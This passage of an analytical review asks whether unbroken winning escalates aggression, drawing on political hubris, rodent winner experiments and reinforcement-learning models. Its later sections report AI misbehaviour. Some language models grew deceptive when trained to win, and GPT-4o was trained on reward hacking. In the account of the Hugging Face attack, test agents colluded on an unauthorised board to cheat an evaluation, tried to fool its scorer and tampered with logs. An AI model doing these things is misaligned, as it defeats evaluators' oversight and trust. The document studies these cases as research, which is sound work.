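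MacSuibhne doubts that passing the test would settle much, because all five steps describe things psychiatrists do, so the method assumes that a condition belongs to psychiatry instead of establishing it. He concludes, in a passage Russell quotes, that "the problem of leaders growing out of control is a political one". Smith (2013), in *Should hubris be a disease?*, reaches a similar conclusion for a practical reason. He thinks definitions of disease are arbitrary, so he asks whether calling hubris a disease would help anyone prevent, detect or treat it, and he doubts that it would.

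Russell replies that "syndrome" means only a set of symptoms that tend to occur together, so Owen doesn't have to prove that hubris is an illness. When Russell described bulimia nervosa in 1979, he called it a separate syndrome without claiming to know its cause, and the ICD later adopted his description. But doctors can examine patients with bulimia nervosa, while Owen's evidence comes from a handful of famous people. Nobody has shown that the 14 features of hubris syndrome cluster in leaders more than they would by chance.

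Russell also suggested simplifying the criteria by replacing the list with a judgement of whether someone in power is behaving dysfunctionally and making unwise, risky decisions that harm the people they represent. Owen welcomed the suggestion. This simpler test avoids the odd combinations that the three-feature rule allows, but it makes hindsight a bigger problem, because people often judge a decision unwise after seeing the harm.

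### Years in office, victories or the loss of restraint

A change in a leader's behaviour need not be a medical disorder, so the dispute over diagnosis does not settle what causes the change. The seven leaders Owen discussed in 2008 allow a rough comparison of tenure and victory as possible causes.

| Leader | Owen's judgement | Approximate years in office | National elections won |
|---|---|---|---|
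| Lloyd George | Syndrome | 6 | 1 |
| Thatcher | Syndrome | 11½ | 3 |
| Bush | Syndrome | 8 | 2 |
| Blair | Syndrome | 10 | 3 |
| Truman | Untouched | 8 | 1 |
| Attlee | Untouched | 6 | 2 |
| Callaghan | Untouched | 3 | 0 |

Thatcher and Blair had the most years in power and the most victories, so their cases can't separate the effects of tenure from those of winning. Among the other leaders, neither tenure nor victories predict well whom Owen judged to have hubris syndrome. Lloyd George and Attlee governed for about equally long, as did Bush and Truman. Attlee won more elections than Lloyd George, although Lloyd George also received credit for winning the First World War. Owen did not choose these seven leaders at random, so the table can't show that tenure and victory are irrelevant.

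The timing of changes within a career is more informative. Thatcher's signs of hubris apparently subsided while Whitelaw was her deputy, even though she kept winning elections. That should not have happened if each victory had strengthened a drive that directly controlled her behaviour. Whitelaw may, however, have restrained her behaviour without weakening her drive. Magyari and colleagues note that Thatcher's use of "we" relative to "I" peaked in the year of her re-election. This fits the idea that victory matters, but one peak could have other causes.

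Nixon's history also provides mixed evidence. Russell reports strong signs of the syndrome after Nixon's landslide re-election in 1972, but Nixon's mental state deteriorated further during his last 18 months in office, as the threat of impeachment grew. That later decline looks more like a reaction to stress than a result of winning. Russell's revised account includes excessive reactions to events such as an impending war or a terrorist attack, and he sees merit in comparing the syndrome with adjustment disorder, a condition that follows a stressful experience.

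Orbán provides a useful test because his time in power was interrupted. He used "we" more after returning to office in 2010 than during his first term. Continuous tenure can't explain that rise, because he had spent the eight years in between out of office. His decisive victory could explain it, but so could the supermajority that came with it, which let him remove limits on his power. After he won again in 2014, his use of "we" did not rise further. The share of "we" verb endings fell slightly, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.052).

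If pronouns measure hubris, Orbán's pattern fits a stable level of hubris better than one that rises with each win. Magyari and colleagues suggest that the effect had reached its peak and that the first re-election may matter most. They had expected a stable level because hubris should persist as long as the conditions that triggered it do. By that reasoning, a leader's hubris depends on how much unchecked power he has now rather than how many times he has won.

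Owen's clearest example of a victory leading to a riskier contest is the Royal Bank of Scotland. He thinks its successful takeover of NatWest encouraged its chief executive, Fred Goodwin, and its chairman to buy ABN Amro, which ended in disaster. But Goodwin, like other executives who made acquisitions, may have been overconfident from the start.

Hereditary monarchs could help to separate the effects of holding power from the effects of winning it, because they may rule for decades without competing for the throne. Selten remarks that members of dynasties such as the Romanovs and Habsburgs did not regard gaining power as a personal achievement. If monarchs developed the same behaviour as elected leaders after as long in power and with as few checks, winning would not be necessary to produce it. Freedman's explanation would apply to both, since he thinks supreme leaders become isolated from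 the effects of their decisions and surrounded by flatterers.

Whether hubris fades after a leader leaves office could also distinguish these explanations. Owen expects the syndrome to fade, but Selten notes anecdotal evidence that the lack of self-criticism often persists. Leaving office can combine a loss of power with a defeat. Thatcher's colleagues forced her out, while Bush left undefeated after the two terms the American constitution allows. If hubris faded equally in both kinds of leader, losing power would be enough to reduce it. If it faded only in defeated leaders, that would look much more like a loser effect.

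## Does an animal that never loses keep growing more aggressive?

An undefeated animal can lose restraint even after the amount it fights has levelled off. Male mice that beat weak opponents every day for weeks usually stop becoming more aggressive towards ordinary rivals, but some start to attack females or helpless males and to ignore signs of surrender. In one experiment, attacks on helpless males increased over a month of victories.

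Researchers can give an animal a nearly perfect record by choosing its opponents. *Neurotransmitter Genes in the Nucleus Accumbens* (Kudryavtseva, Smagin and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that Kudryavtseva's group has used for many years. Two male mice live on either side of a transparent partition with holes, so they can see, hear and smell each other. Once a day, the researchers remove the partition for ten minutes. One mouse dominates the other within two or three encounters. The winner then stays in its own cage and keeps meeting mice that have lost, for 20 days in all. To protect the losers, the researchers end an encounter early if a strong attack lasts three minutes.

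This procedure has the self-selection problem, because the mice start at equal weight and the researchers don't decide which of them wins. The winners may have been more aggressive than the control mice before their first fight. Changes in each winner over time are therefore better evidence than differences between winners and controls.

### How often and how hard winners attack

In *Altered Hippocampal Neurogenesis and Amygdalar Neuronal Activity in Adult Mice*, Smagin, Park and colleagues (2015) used this procedure on four strains of mice for 21 days. Depending on the strain, between 67% and 95% of the males fought. On the last day, winners from one common strain, C57BL/Icg, waited an average of three minutes before attacking and attacked for only 34 seconds of the ten-minute encounter. Winners from another strain attacked for 126 seconds. All these mice had been winning for three weeks,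 so a record of victories is a poor guide to how much an animal attacks. Smagin and colleagues filmed only the final encounter, so these figures don't show whether attacks had increased over the three weeks.

Mutovina, Sapronova and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonged Aggressive Experience Accelerates Resolution of Inflammation in Blood and Microglia*, had 46 male mice from CD1, a genetically varied laboratory strain, fight a weaker male every day for 30 days and measured how their behaviour changed. About 24% became less aggressive towards a moving opponent. Another 40% attacked strongly throughout, with no significant change. The remaining 36% also attacked moving opponents strongly throughout, but they increasingly attacked a male that couldn't move too.

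Mutovina and colleagues report no increase in attacks on a moving opponent in any of these groups. They sorted the mice by the same measures they then compared, which may exaggerate the differences between the groups. But the sorting can't easily explain why none of them showed an increase.

Shorter experiments also suggest that attacks level off. In *Effect of Aggressive Experience in Female Syrian Hamsters on Glutamate Receptor Expression*, 24 hamsters fought for five minutes on each of five days. By the fourth day they attacked sooner than on the first, but they never attacked more often than on the first. *Deletion of the P/Q-Type Calcium Channel from Serotonergic Neurons Drives Male Aggression* reports that aggression in two lines of mutant mice peaked on the eighth or ninth day of repeated tests.

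The tests limit how much aggression they can measure, because the time before the first attack can't fall below zero and a mouse can't attack for longer than the encounter lasts. However, the C57BL/Icg winners were far from both limits after 21 days.

Even a large rise in a laboratory mouse's aggression may not be extreme for its species. *The vicious cycle towards violence* (2009), from the University of Groningen, explains that a century of domestication has made laboratory rats and mice unusually docile. Researchers can make them more aggressive in many ways, but their aggression mostly stays within the normal range of their wild ancestors.

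### Attacks on females and helpless males

De Boer, Koolhaas, Caramaschi and other Groningen researchers distinguish violence from intense aggression. An animal can attack quickly and often without being violent. A violent rat or mouse attacks without the usual threats, continues after its rival has submitted, and bites vulnerable places such as the head and belly. It also attacks animals that a male would normally leave alone, such as females and anaesthetised males.

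The share of animals that become violent varies widely between experiments.

| Animals | Victories | Sign of lost restraint | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats recently descended from wild ones | 10–25 | Ignoring submission; attacking females and anaesthetised males | 8–12% |
| CD1 mice | 30 days of fights | Attacking an immobilised male | 36% |
| Mice bred to attack quickly | 3–5 | Attacking females and anaesthetised males | 80–90% |

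Repeated victory doesn't make every animal violent. The Groningen researchers compared violent rats with inexperienced ones and with rats that had also won repeatedly but still fought normally. The violent rats had been fairly or very aggressive to begin with. From the start, Mutovina's most violent mice also attacked the immobilised male sooner and for longer than the others did.

The same mice still became more violent, attacking the immobilised male for longer after 30 days than at the beginning. This is the clearest evidence of escalation in an undefeated animal, but it is unclear whether the increase would have continued. When Mutovina and colleagues tested the mice again after the fights had stopped, the attacks were still longer than at the start. By then some of the mice had received a bacterial substance that causes inflammation, but it did not reduce their aggression.

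The 80–90% figure may reflect breeding as well as winning, because the Groningen researchers compared these specially bred mice with less aggressive lines. *Aggression, Aggression-Related Psychopathologies and Their Models* describes three lines of mice that different laboratories bred for aggression. All three fight excessively, but their behaviour differs markedly, so findings about winning streaks in one line may not apply to another.

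*Altered Expression of Genes Associated with Major Neurotransmitter Systems* reports a similar division among winners in Kudryavtseva's procedure. The most aggressive winners kept attacking no matter what the loser did, pausing only for short rests. Others usually stopped when the loser submitted or kept still. Earlier experiments by Kudryavtseva's group found that some winners would also attack a juvenile, a female, or a much heavier and stronger male, even though attacking a stronger male risks a loss.

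### Serotonin after repeated victories

Among Groningen rats without a long record of victories, the more aggressive ones had higher levels of the chemical messenger serotonin, or of its breakdown product, in the fluid around the brain. This was at odds with what researchers long believed, that serotonin generally inhibits aggression. After repeated victories, serotonin turnover in the frontal cortex was low in the violent rats but not in those that still fought normally.

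Low serotonin activity is therefore associated with the loss of restraint rather than with winning. It might cause violence or result from it. In the mice bred for quick attacks, prefrontal serotonin was lower than in the other lines only after repeated fights, which is some evidence that the fighting came first.

The Groningen researchers suggest that the problem starts with normal negative feedback. Serotonin neurons have receptors that detect serotonin and reduce its further release. Repeated victories made one type of these receptors more sensitive, while repeated defeats made it less sensitive. If the receptors become too sensitive, they could reduce serotonin activity so much that the animal loses control of its aggression.

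Kudryavtseva and colleagues found less evidence for this explanation in the nucleus accumbens. Twenty days of winning changed the activity of several serotonin-related genes there, but many returned to normal after two weeks without fights, even though the mice were more aggressive than before. They conclude that serotonin changes in this region are probably not the main cause. Their result doesn't rule out a role for the frontal cortex.

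### Working for the chance to fight

If winning is rewarding, an undefeated animal might seek out more fights even when it no longer fights any harder. Researchers can test this by giving a mouse a lever that brings it an opponent.

For *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*, Goodwin, Anumolu and colleagues (2026) selected CD1 males that attacked an intruder in their home cage. They then gave 35 of these mice up to twelve chances a day to press a lever and fight a younger, subordinate male for two minutes. Over seven days, the mice pressed more often and more quickly, and attacked more. A comparison group of 31 mice met intruders about as often without having to press a lever, and attacked about as much.

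This shows that mice will work for a fight, but it doesn't show that their desire to fight grew each day. A mouse doesn't know what the lever does on its first day, so its presses would increase as it learned, even if its desire to fight stayed the same. The experiment also couldn't have detected unlimited growth, because it limited mice to twelve opponents a day.

A better measure is how much effort a mouse will make for one fight. *Compulsive Addiction-like Aggressive Behavior in Mice* describes a test in which CD1 mice had to press more times for each new opponent. According to the abstract in NIDA's *Featured Paper of the Month* (2017), about 19% of the mice behaved as if addicted to fighting. They worked harder for opponents, were less likely to choose another reward instead, were more likely to start seeking fights again after a break, and were less deterred by punishment. The researchers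 used a statistical method to sort the mice into groups, so the exact percentage depends partly on where the boundaries between groups fall. These mice may also have been different from the start, so the result doesn't show that winning changed them.

Waiting for a fight can make it more intense. In *Translational models of adaptive and excessive fighting*, Covington, Newman and colleagues (2019) describe mice that had to wait up to ten minutes before a response would bring them an opponent. These mice attacked far more fiercely than usual. But they fought at normal levels when an intruder appeared in their home cage, so the training had not made them more violent in general. The researchers suggest that the wait produces something like frustration, because the mice had more of the stress hormone corticosterone and began to dig and jump more as the wait neared its end.

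The desire to fight can also change separately from the fighting. Covington and colleagues describe mice that received alcohol every day for a week. The mice continued to fight badly, but within a few days they regained their willingness to work for a fight, and a low dose of alcohol later made them work harder than before. A researcher who counted only attacks would have missed this change.

The lever experiments also help answer whether seeking a fight requires dopamine even when attacking doesn't, which the dopamine experiments on expert fighters left open. Covington and colleagues report that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens selectively reduced the effort mice made to reach an opponent. The title of Golden, Jin and colleagues (2019), *Nucleus Accumbens Drd1-Expressing Neurons Control Aggression Self-Administration and Aggression Seeking in Mice*, attributes control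 of both fighting and seeking fights to one type of dopamine-sensitive neuron. The study also confirms that CD1 males return to seeking fights after a period without them. Seeking a fight may therefore still require dopamine.

### Two weeks without a fight

Smagin and colleagues found that eight male C57BL/Icg mice were more aggressive after a rest from fighting, which suggests that aggression does not simply fade when the victories stop. After the mice had won fights for 21 days, the researchers kept the partition closed for two weeks, then let the same mice fight again.

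| | Before the break | After the break |
|---|---|---|
| Time before first attack | 113 seconds | 42 seconds |
| Total time attacking | 27 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Average length of an attack | 3.5 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| Number of attacks | 6.5 | 9.8 (not significantly different) |

The evidence is limited because the changes in the first two rows only just reached statistical significance, and there was no comparison group of winners that kept fighting during those two weeks. But Kudryavtseva and colleagues also found that winners spent more time near the partition and were more hostile after such a break.

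The recurrence at the start doesn't predict this rise unless the gain is above one. Each fight may satisfy the drive for a while, as a meal reduces hunger. To use invented numbers, suppose a winner's underlying drive is 10 and daily fighting temporarily lowers its aggression by 4, to 6. If the drive fades to 9 during a two-week break and the effect of recent fights disappears completely, the mouse's aggression rises from 6 to 9 even though its drive has weakened.

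Kudryavtseva and colleagues compare the rise in aggression after the break to drug withdrawal. In their group's earlier work, naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, reduced aggression in mice with two days of fighting experience but not in those with 20 days. They think repeated winning may make the brain tolerant to its own opioids, so that a mouse without fights feels discomfort that drives it to attack. But the differences in gene activity between winners and controls partly reversed during the break. In the nucleus accumbens, the number of genes that differed fell from 2,629 after 20 days of winning to 1,111 after the break. The researchers attribute the rise in aggression to genes that still differed or that changed during the break, but the timing alone can't show that those genes caused it.

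I think frustration is at least as plausible an explanation. During the break, each winner could still see and smell a defeated male but couldn't reach it, much like Covington's mice waiting for an opponent. Stagkourakis and colleagues tested their mice a month after the first fight, and Lin's group isolated winners for a week. The mice mostly stayed aggressive, but neither group reported a comparable rise. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping some winners next to a defeated male during the break and others alone.

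### Limits inside the animal and in the world

Kudryavtseva's procedure removes most of the usual dangers of fighting. The winners meet defeated males one at a time, so they have little reason to fear retaliation and none to fear a coalition. Mutovina's mice fought males of the C57BL/6 strain, which are usually mild opponents. The systematic review *Aggression in Group-Housed Male Mice* found that C57BL/6 mice were less aggressive than another strain in six comparisons and more aggressive in only one. If such winners' aggression still levels off, the limit must come largely from inside the animal or from the losers' submission.

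An animal that never lost would still have several internal limits on its aggression. The connections in the attack circuit seem to have a maximum useful strength, since artificially strengthening them no longer made a difference after five days of victories. Testosterone is also limited, because a high level causes the brain to signal for less of it. In trained mice, it had stopped rising after three days. But limiting the hormone doesn't erase the changes that earlier fights made in the brain. If the aggressive drive fades faster when it is stronger, that would also keep it from growing indefinitely.

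Fatigue is a weaker limit because, although it ends a fight, the animal can fight again the next day. The most aggressive winners needed only short rests before attacking again, so fatigue may reduce how long an animal attacks without making it less eager to attack.

Submission limits aggression only if the loser yields and the winner responds by stopping. In a settled hierarchy, lower-ranking animals yield early, so the dominant animal has less reason to attack. Rivalan (2024) describes aggression in social groups as typically short and aimed at gaining or keeping resources such as territory, mates and food. Early submission can restrain a dominant animal that has never lost, and it could work especially well when that animal always wins. But it fails once the winner ignores surrender, so a winner that stops responding to submission is a more serious problem than one that attacks modestly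 more often.

Injury and retaliation can restrain a winner without defeating it, as long as winning still hurts. Coalitions can restrain it by withholding help or making it suffer for each win. The punishment experiments suggest that such consequences deter most mice but work less well on the fifth of mice that seek fights most persistently. An animal that no rival could hurt and that needed no help would face none of these consequences.

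Ageing curbs aggression partly by weakening animals, so that they start to lose fights. An animal that never lost would not experience this effect, though age could still reduce its energy or change its hormones.

If winners learn about their own strength from their victories, an animal that kept beating stronger rivals might keep changing for longer than one that beat a defeated mouse for the twentieth time. This is almost untested because the opponents were weak. Most of the animals studied were also male.

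The experiments are also short compared with a mouse's life, which can last about two years. In the recurrence with c = 1 and a drive that starts at zero, thirty wins produce a drive of about 164 with a gain of 1.1 but only 9.6 with a gain of 0.9. A month of daily fights should be long enough to reveal such rapid growth. But with gains of 1.01 and 0.99, the drive would be about 35 and 26, which researchers could easily fail to tell apart. After 700 daily wins, the drive would be over 100,000 with a gain of 1.01 and just under 100 with a gain of 0.99.

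## Do artificial learners rewarded for winning become more aggressive?

Artificial learners rewarded for winning usually become more aggressive at first, but whether a long winning streak keeps making them more aggressive depends on how they learn. Under some learning rules, the effect of each further win shrinks to almost nothing, while under others the preference for attack keeps growing or only increasingly large victories earn a reward. In simulated groups of learning animals, most fighting stops early because the losers learn to yield. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can become more confident as they argue and bet more as they gamble, but the experiments that found this do not isolate the effect of winning a contest.

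### Three ways to learn from a win

Suppose an agent can attack or yield in each contest, every attack wins, a win is worth 1 and yielding is worth 0.

Value learning uses the reward prediction error described earlier. After each attack, the agent corrects V, its estimate of the reward, by a fraction α of the error:

V(next) = V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward the agent received. With r = 1, α = 0.1 and V starting at zero, each win closes a tenth of the gap between V and 1, so V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n wins. It reaches 0.65 after 10 wins and 0.995 after 50. By then the error has fallen from 1 to 0.005, so further wins barely change V. V has a setpoint at 1, the true value of a win. This is the earlier recurrence with c = 0.1 and a loop gain of 0.9.

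In policy-gradient learning, the agent adjusts its preference for attack directly. If θ is that preference, the agent attacks with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). In the simplest version, each attack changes the preference as follows:

θ(next) = θ + α·r·(1 − p)

The factor 1 − p makes a reward matter less when the agent was already likely to attack. Yielding earns no reward, so it leaves the probability of attack unchanged. The table uses α = 0.1 for both rules.

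| Winning attacks | Value learning: V | Policy gradient: preference θ | Policy gradient: chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.51 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 4.57 | 99.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 6.90 | 99.9% |

During a winning streak, the preference grows more and more slowly, but it never falls and has no upper limit. The rate of attacks levels off even though the preference keeps growing.

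The two rules differ most when the agent starts to lose. If a loss gives a reward of 0, seven losses cut V from 1 to 0.48, but they don't change the policy-gradient agent's preferences, so it keeps attacking as often as before. If a loss gives a reward of −1, each loss lowers that agent's preference for attacking about as much as a win would have raised it. After 1,000 wins, it would need about 1,000 losses to return to a 50% chance of attacking.

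Programmers often subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward so that the agent learns only from results that are better or worse than usual. This weakens the effect of each win during an unbroken streak. But when the agent occasionally yields and earns nothing, that worse-than-usual result pushes the agent back towards attacking. On average these two changes cancel out, so the agent's preference for attacking keeps growing.

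An agent could also receive a reward only for improving on its last result. If it wins every contest by 5 points, it earns 5 for the first win and nothing afterwards. To earn 1 in each later contest, it has to win the second by 6, the third by 7, and the fifty-first by 55. The agent therefore has a reason to keep competing only if it might win by a larger margin.

If the agent compares each result with its best ever, the standard it must beat can rise but never fall. If it compares each result with the last one, a narrow win or a defeat lowers the standard. Suppose no victory can exceed 100 points. The agent can never collect more than 100 in total if it loses as much reward for a decline as it gains for an equal improvement. But if declines carry no penalty, it can collect rewards forever by alternating narrow victories with crushing ones.

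### Simulated animals that learn when to fight

These calculations assume that attacks always win, but in a real group the opponents learn too. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) extends a model that Leimar published in 2021. The simulations covered 2,000 groups of eight animals. In each round of a contest, an animal either acts aggressively or submits. Aggression brings a reward, but if both animals are aggressive, each also receives a penalty, which is larger against a stronger opponent.

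The animals learn by an actor-critic method, which combines the first two rules above. The critic estimates how much reward to expect, and the actor adjusts the preference for aggression. Part of that preference applies to one opponent and part applies to all opponents. The general part produces winner and loser effects, because an animal rewarded for aggression against one rival becomes more likely to attack a stranger.

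Leimar and Bshary let the learning rates, the reward for aggression and the degree of generalisation evolve over thousands of generations. Each pair in the resulting groups had ten opportunities for a contest, but nearly all pairs settled dominance at the first opportunity, so most of the fighting came early. In some later contests, one animal displayed and the other submitted without a fight. Stronger animals usually ranked higher, with a correlation between rank and fighting ability of 0.85 to 0.89 in most versions of the model.

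The top animals fought less as their records improved, but they were still ready to fight. Leimar and Bshary matched the survivors with new opponents of equal ability and no experience. Top-ranked animals showed a winner effect, while lower-ranked ones showed a considerably stronger loser effect. The top-ranked animals also took the most damage, because they were prepared to fight hard against an equal. A learner can therefore fight little among rivals that have given up and still escalate against a newcomer.

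This peace depended on fighting being harmful. When Leimar and Bshary removed both the risk of death and the loss of fighting ability from injury, the animals kept fighting and no hierarchy formed. They had evolved not to submit because fighting no longer harmed them. Winning streaks didn't cause the fighting, since no animal established dominance over the others.

Winner effects in such a model also depend on how much animals generalise from one opponent to others. In one case in a later model, from *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, the general part of the preference evolved a weight of only about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most of what those animals learned about aggression applied only to the opponent they learned it from.

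A learner's reward for aggression need not match the real benefit. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024), in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, found that learners in competitive games, including Hawk-Dove, readily evolve biased valuations of their own actions. A designer who chooses an artificial agent's rewards could introduce a similar bias.

### Game-playing agents since 2017

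*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, is an early study of aggression among agents that learned by playing computer games. In Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, the other is also rewarded if it is close enough. Two wolves can protect the carcass from scavengers, so each can earn more than it would alone. How much the wolves learned to cooperate depended on the size of this bonus and how close they had to be.

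In both games, the agents learned whatever behavior earned rewards in their environment. The study did not compare agents that had recently won with agents that had recently lost, so it provides little evidence about winner effects.

*SocialJax* (2025) provides a suite of such games for testing agents. Researchers have also trained populations of agents that formed dominance hierarchies similar to those of chickens, mice and fish. The agents enforced these hierarchies and passed them on to new populations, although they had no built-in reward for rank. An artificial agent may therefore learn to dominate others without a drive for dominance, because dominating them helps it get something else.

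### Confidence that rises before anyone has won

A language model normally stops learning when its training ends. After that, winning one contest can affect its behavior in the next only through the text it receives, such as a record of earlier results.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten language models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speech to 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of debates, both sides put their chance of winning above 75%. Confidence also rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%, when models debated identical copies of themselves. It rose from 50% to 57.1% even when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%.

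Winning can't have caused this rise in confidence, because the models stated their confidence before any judge had given a verdict. The rise is more like that in crickets, which fought for longer after researchers had interrupted their earlier fights. Each model also stated its confidence before it saw its opponent's latest speech, so it had seen more of its own speeches than its opponent's. That may explain why confidence was high, but not why it rose, since the relative imbalance shrank from one speech against none to three against two.

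In *CRAwDAD* (2025), models that gave up their own answer during a debate often became more confident in their opponent's answer. So the losing side of an argument can gain confidence too, although the researchers had instructed these models to be confident.

Threats can make models more hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told four models that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. They scored the debates for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery. The score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under the threat on persuasive essays, and from 0.07 to 0.19 on factual questions. Feedback from a fair judge lowered the score for persuasive essays to 0.71.

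Ma and colleagues then told each model once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked it to explain the result. They report that winners tended to credit their performance while losers more often blamed competitive tactics, which resembles self-attribution bias. Averaged over the four models, however, 80% of answers credited performance for a win and 78% blamed performance for a loss. o3 and Grok 4 showed the reported difference, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 showed the opposite.

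This part of the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of winning, because the same model received both results. But no second debate followed, so it can't show whether news of a victory would have made a model more aggressive.

A model can also attack without having won anything. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), pairs of agents faced extreme scarcity in a simulated world. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. The other five models never attacked. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had only six trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

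### Bets after wins and losses

Gambling experiments test risk-taking rather than aggression, but they make it easier to assign wins and losses at random. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying back three times the stake, so the models lost an average of 10% of what they bet. When they could choose their own bets, the share of their balance they staked rose by 28% after a win and by 58% after a loss.

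These figures overstate the escalation because Lee and colleagues counted every fall as zero. A model that alternately doubled and halved its share would average a 50% rise, even though its share had no upward trend. Part of the rise after losses is also automatic, since a $10 bet becomes a larger share of a shrinking balance. Even so, the results don't suggest that winning was the main cause of larger bets.

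Another of their experiments points to losses more directly. When LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, had to stake $70 every round, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. It went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose one stake at the start and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose a new stake every round, with the same $70 limit.

The models sometimes raised their own targets as well. In a related investment game, models told to set a goal raised it during play in nearly half of games, compared with 11–17% when they were not told to set one. The figures are 25–37% and about zero if only explicitly stated goals are counted. A model that raises its target resembles an agent rewarded only for improvement, because reaching the target no longer gives it a reason to stop.

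In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) varied earlier gains and losses in written gambling scenarios and asked models for their next bet and preferred level of risk, collecting more than 50,000 responses. After a gain that was still at stake, the models bet less but said they preferred more risk. After a large loss that was still at stake, they bet more and also said they preferred more risk. Whether a gain makes a model bolder therefore depends on how researchers measure boldness.

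Trading simulations don't show a simple winner effect either. In Margolin's unfinished working paper, *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a small model, Gemma 3 12B, traded silver for a bank. Memos from its managers reported either a $4 million profit or a $4 million loss, and they raised the model's trading volume 10- to 19-fold. The memos also promised expansion after another profit and threatened closure after another loss, so the earlier result alone may not explain the increase. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), AI traders tended to sell assets that had gained value, which reduces the amount they have at risk after a success.

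Comparing models that often win with models that often lose would be misleading, as it is in animals, because aggression can itself lead to wins. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that differed in risk-taking against each other. GPT-5.4 played aggressively and won 30.8% of the time, while the more cautious Gemini and Qwen models won 8.1% and 12.1%. GPT-5.4's aggressive style seems to have produced its wins, so a link between past wins and aggression would not show that winning had changed any of the models.

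### Training a model to win

Winning can also change a language model itself if developers train it on its successes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for the approval of customers, voters and social media users. They report that this training produced misaligned behaviour even when they instructed the models to remain truthful.

This experiment comes closest of these to rewarding a model for winning, but deception may have helped the models win. If so, training reinforced the deception directly, without any general effect of winning. To test this, researchers could train a second group of models on wins assigned at random. If those models also became more deceptive, winning itself would be a more likely cause.

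There is also limited evidence that rewarded misconduct spreads to other tasks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in the scoring to earn a reward without doing the task properly. The model scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, the same as a comparison model. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became more active, which they treat as a possible early warning. The training used examples of cheating rather than victories over rivals, so any spread would not be a winner effect.

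### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a coordinated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents seem to have had an aim other than dominating the company, although the attack could look like an attempt to do that.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The agents they investigated were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working separately, used an unauthorised message board and found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent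 days trying to make the automated scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the discussion on the message board concerned challenges that were impossible to pass honestly. It quotes the investigators as saying that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". Conformity may also have contributed. In reasoning quoted by Margolin, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but noted that its peers were doing it.

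Nothing in this account suggests that winning had made the agents aggressive. Many were working on tasks they could not pass, and they were trying to get a score rather than to make anyone submit. The investigators had to infer these motives from the agents' behaviour and written reasoning, which may not fully reveal why the agents acted. Giving similar agents the scorer's code in advance would be a more direct test. Agents that wanted only to understand the scorer would then have little reason to attack, while agents with a drive to dominate would have as much reason as before.

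## Would an AGI with human-like dominance drives escalate if it never lost?

Its dominance drive might escalate, but probably only if its programmers also copied the process that strengthens the drive after a win. Nobody has built such an agent, so most of the case for escalation rests on argument. An agent whose drive never grew could still become more domineering as people lost the power to resist it.

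### A learner whose programmers choose its rewards

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes brain-like AGI as a form of actor-critic learning, the method that Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals used. Unlike those animals, it would also learn a model of the world and plan with it. Programmers can write any reward function they want into its source code. The human equivalent of this function is a set of innate drives, such as the one that makes eating rewarding when a person is hungry.

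Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains that Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem acquires knowledge from experience, and the steering subsystem, mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and rewards that shape this learning. For example, a child needs the learning subsystem to find out what a chess tournament is, while the steering subsystem makes pain feel bad without any learning.

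Byrnes imagines that researchers have worked out how the brain produces intelligence and built an AGI that works the same way. It turns out to be a "ruthless sociopath AI" that lies and cheats to earn its reward, and the researchers ask him what reward function to write instead. In another post from 2026, Byrnes says that language models still get most of their power from imitation. If so, they are a poor guide to such a system.

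### Which human drives to copy

Byrnes reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too. Human drives sometimes produce compassion, helpfulness and respect for norms, so he studies how they do this.

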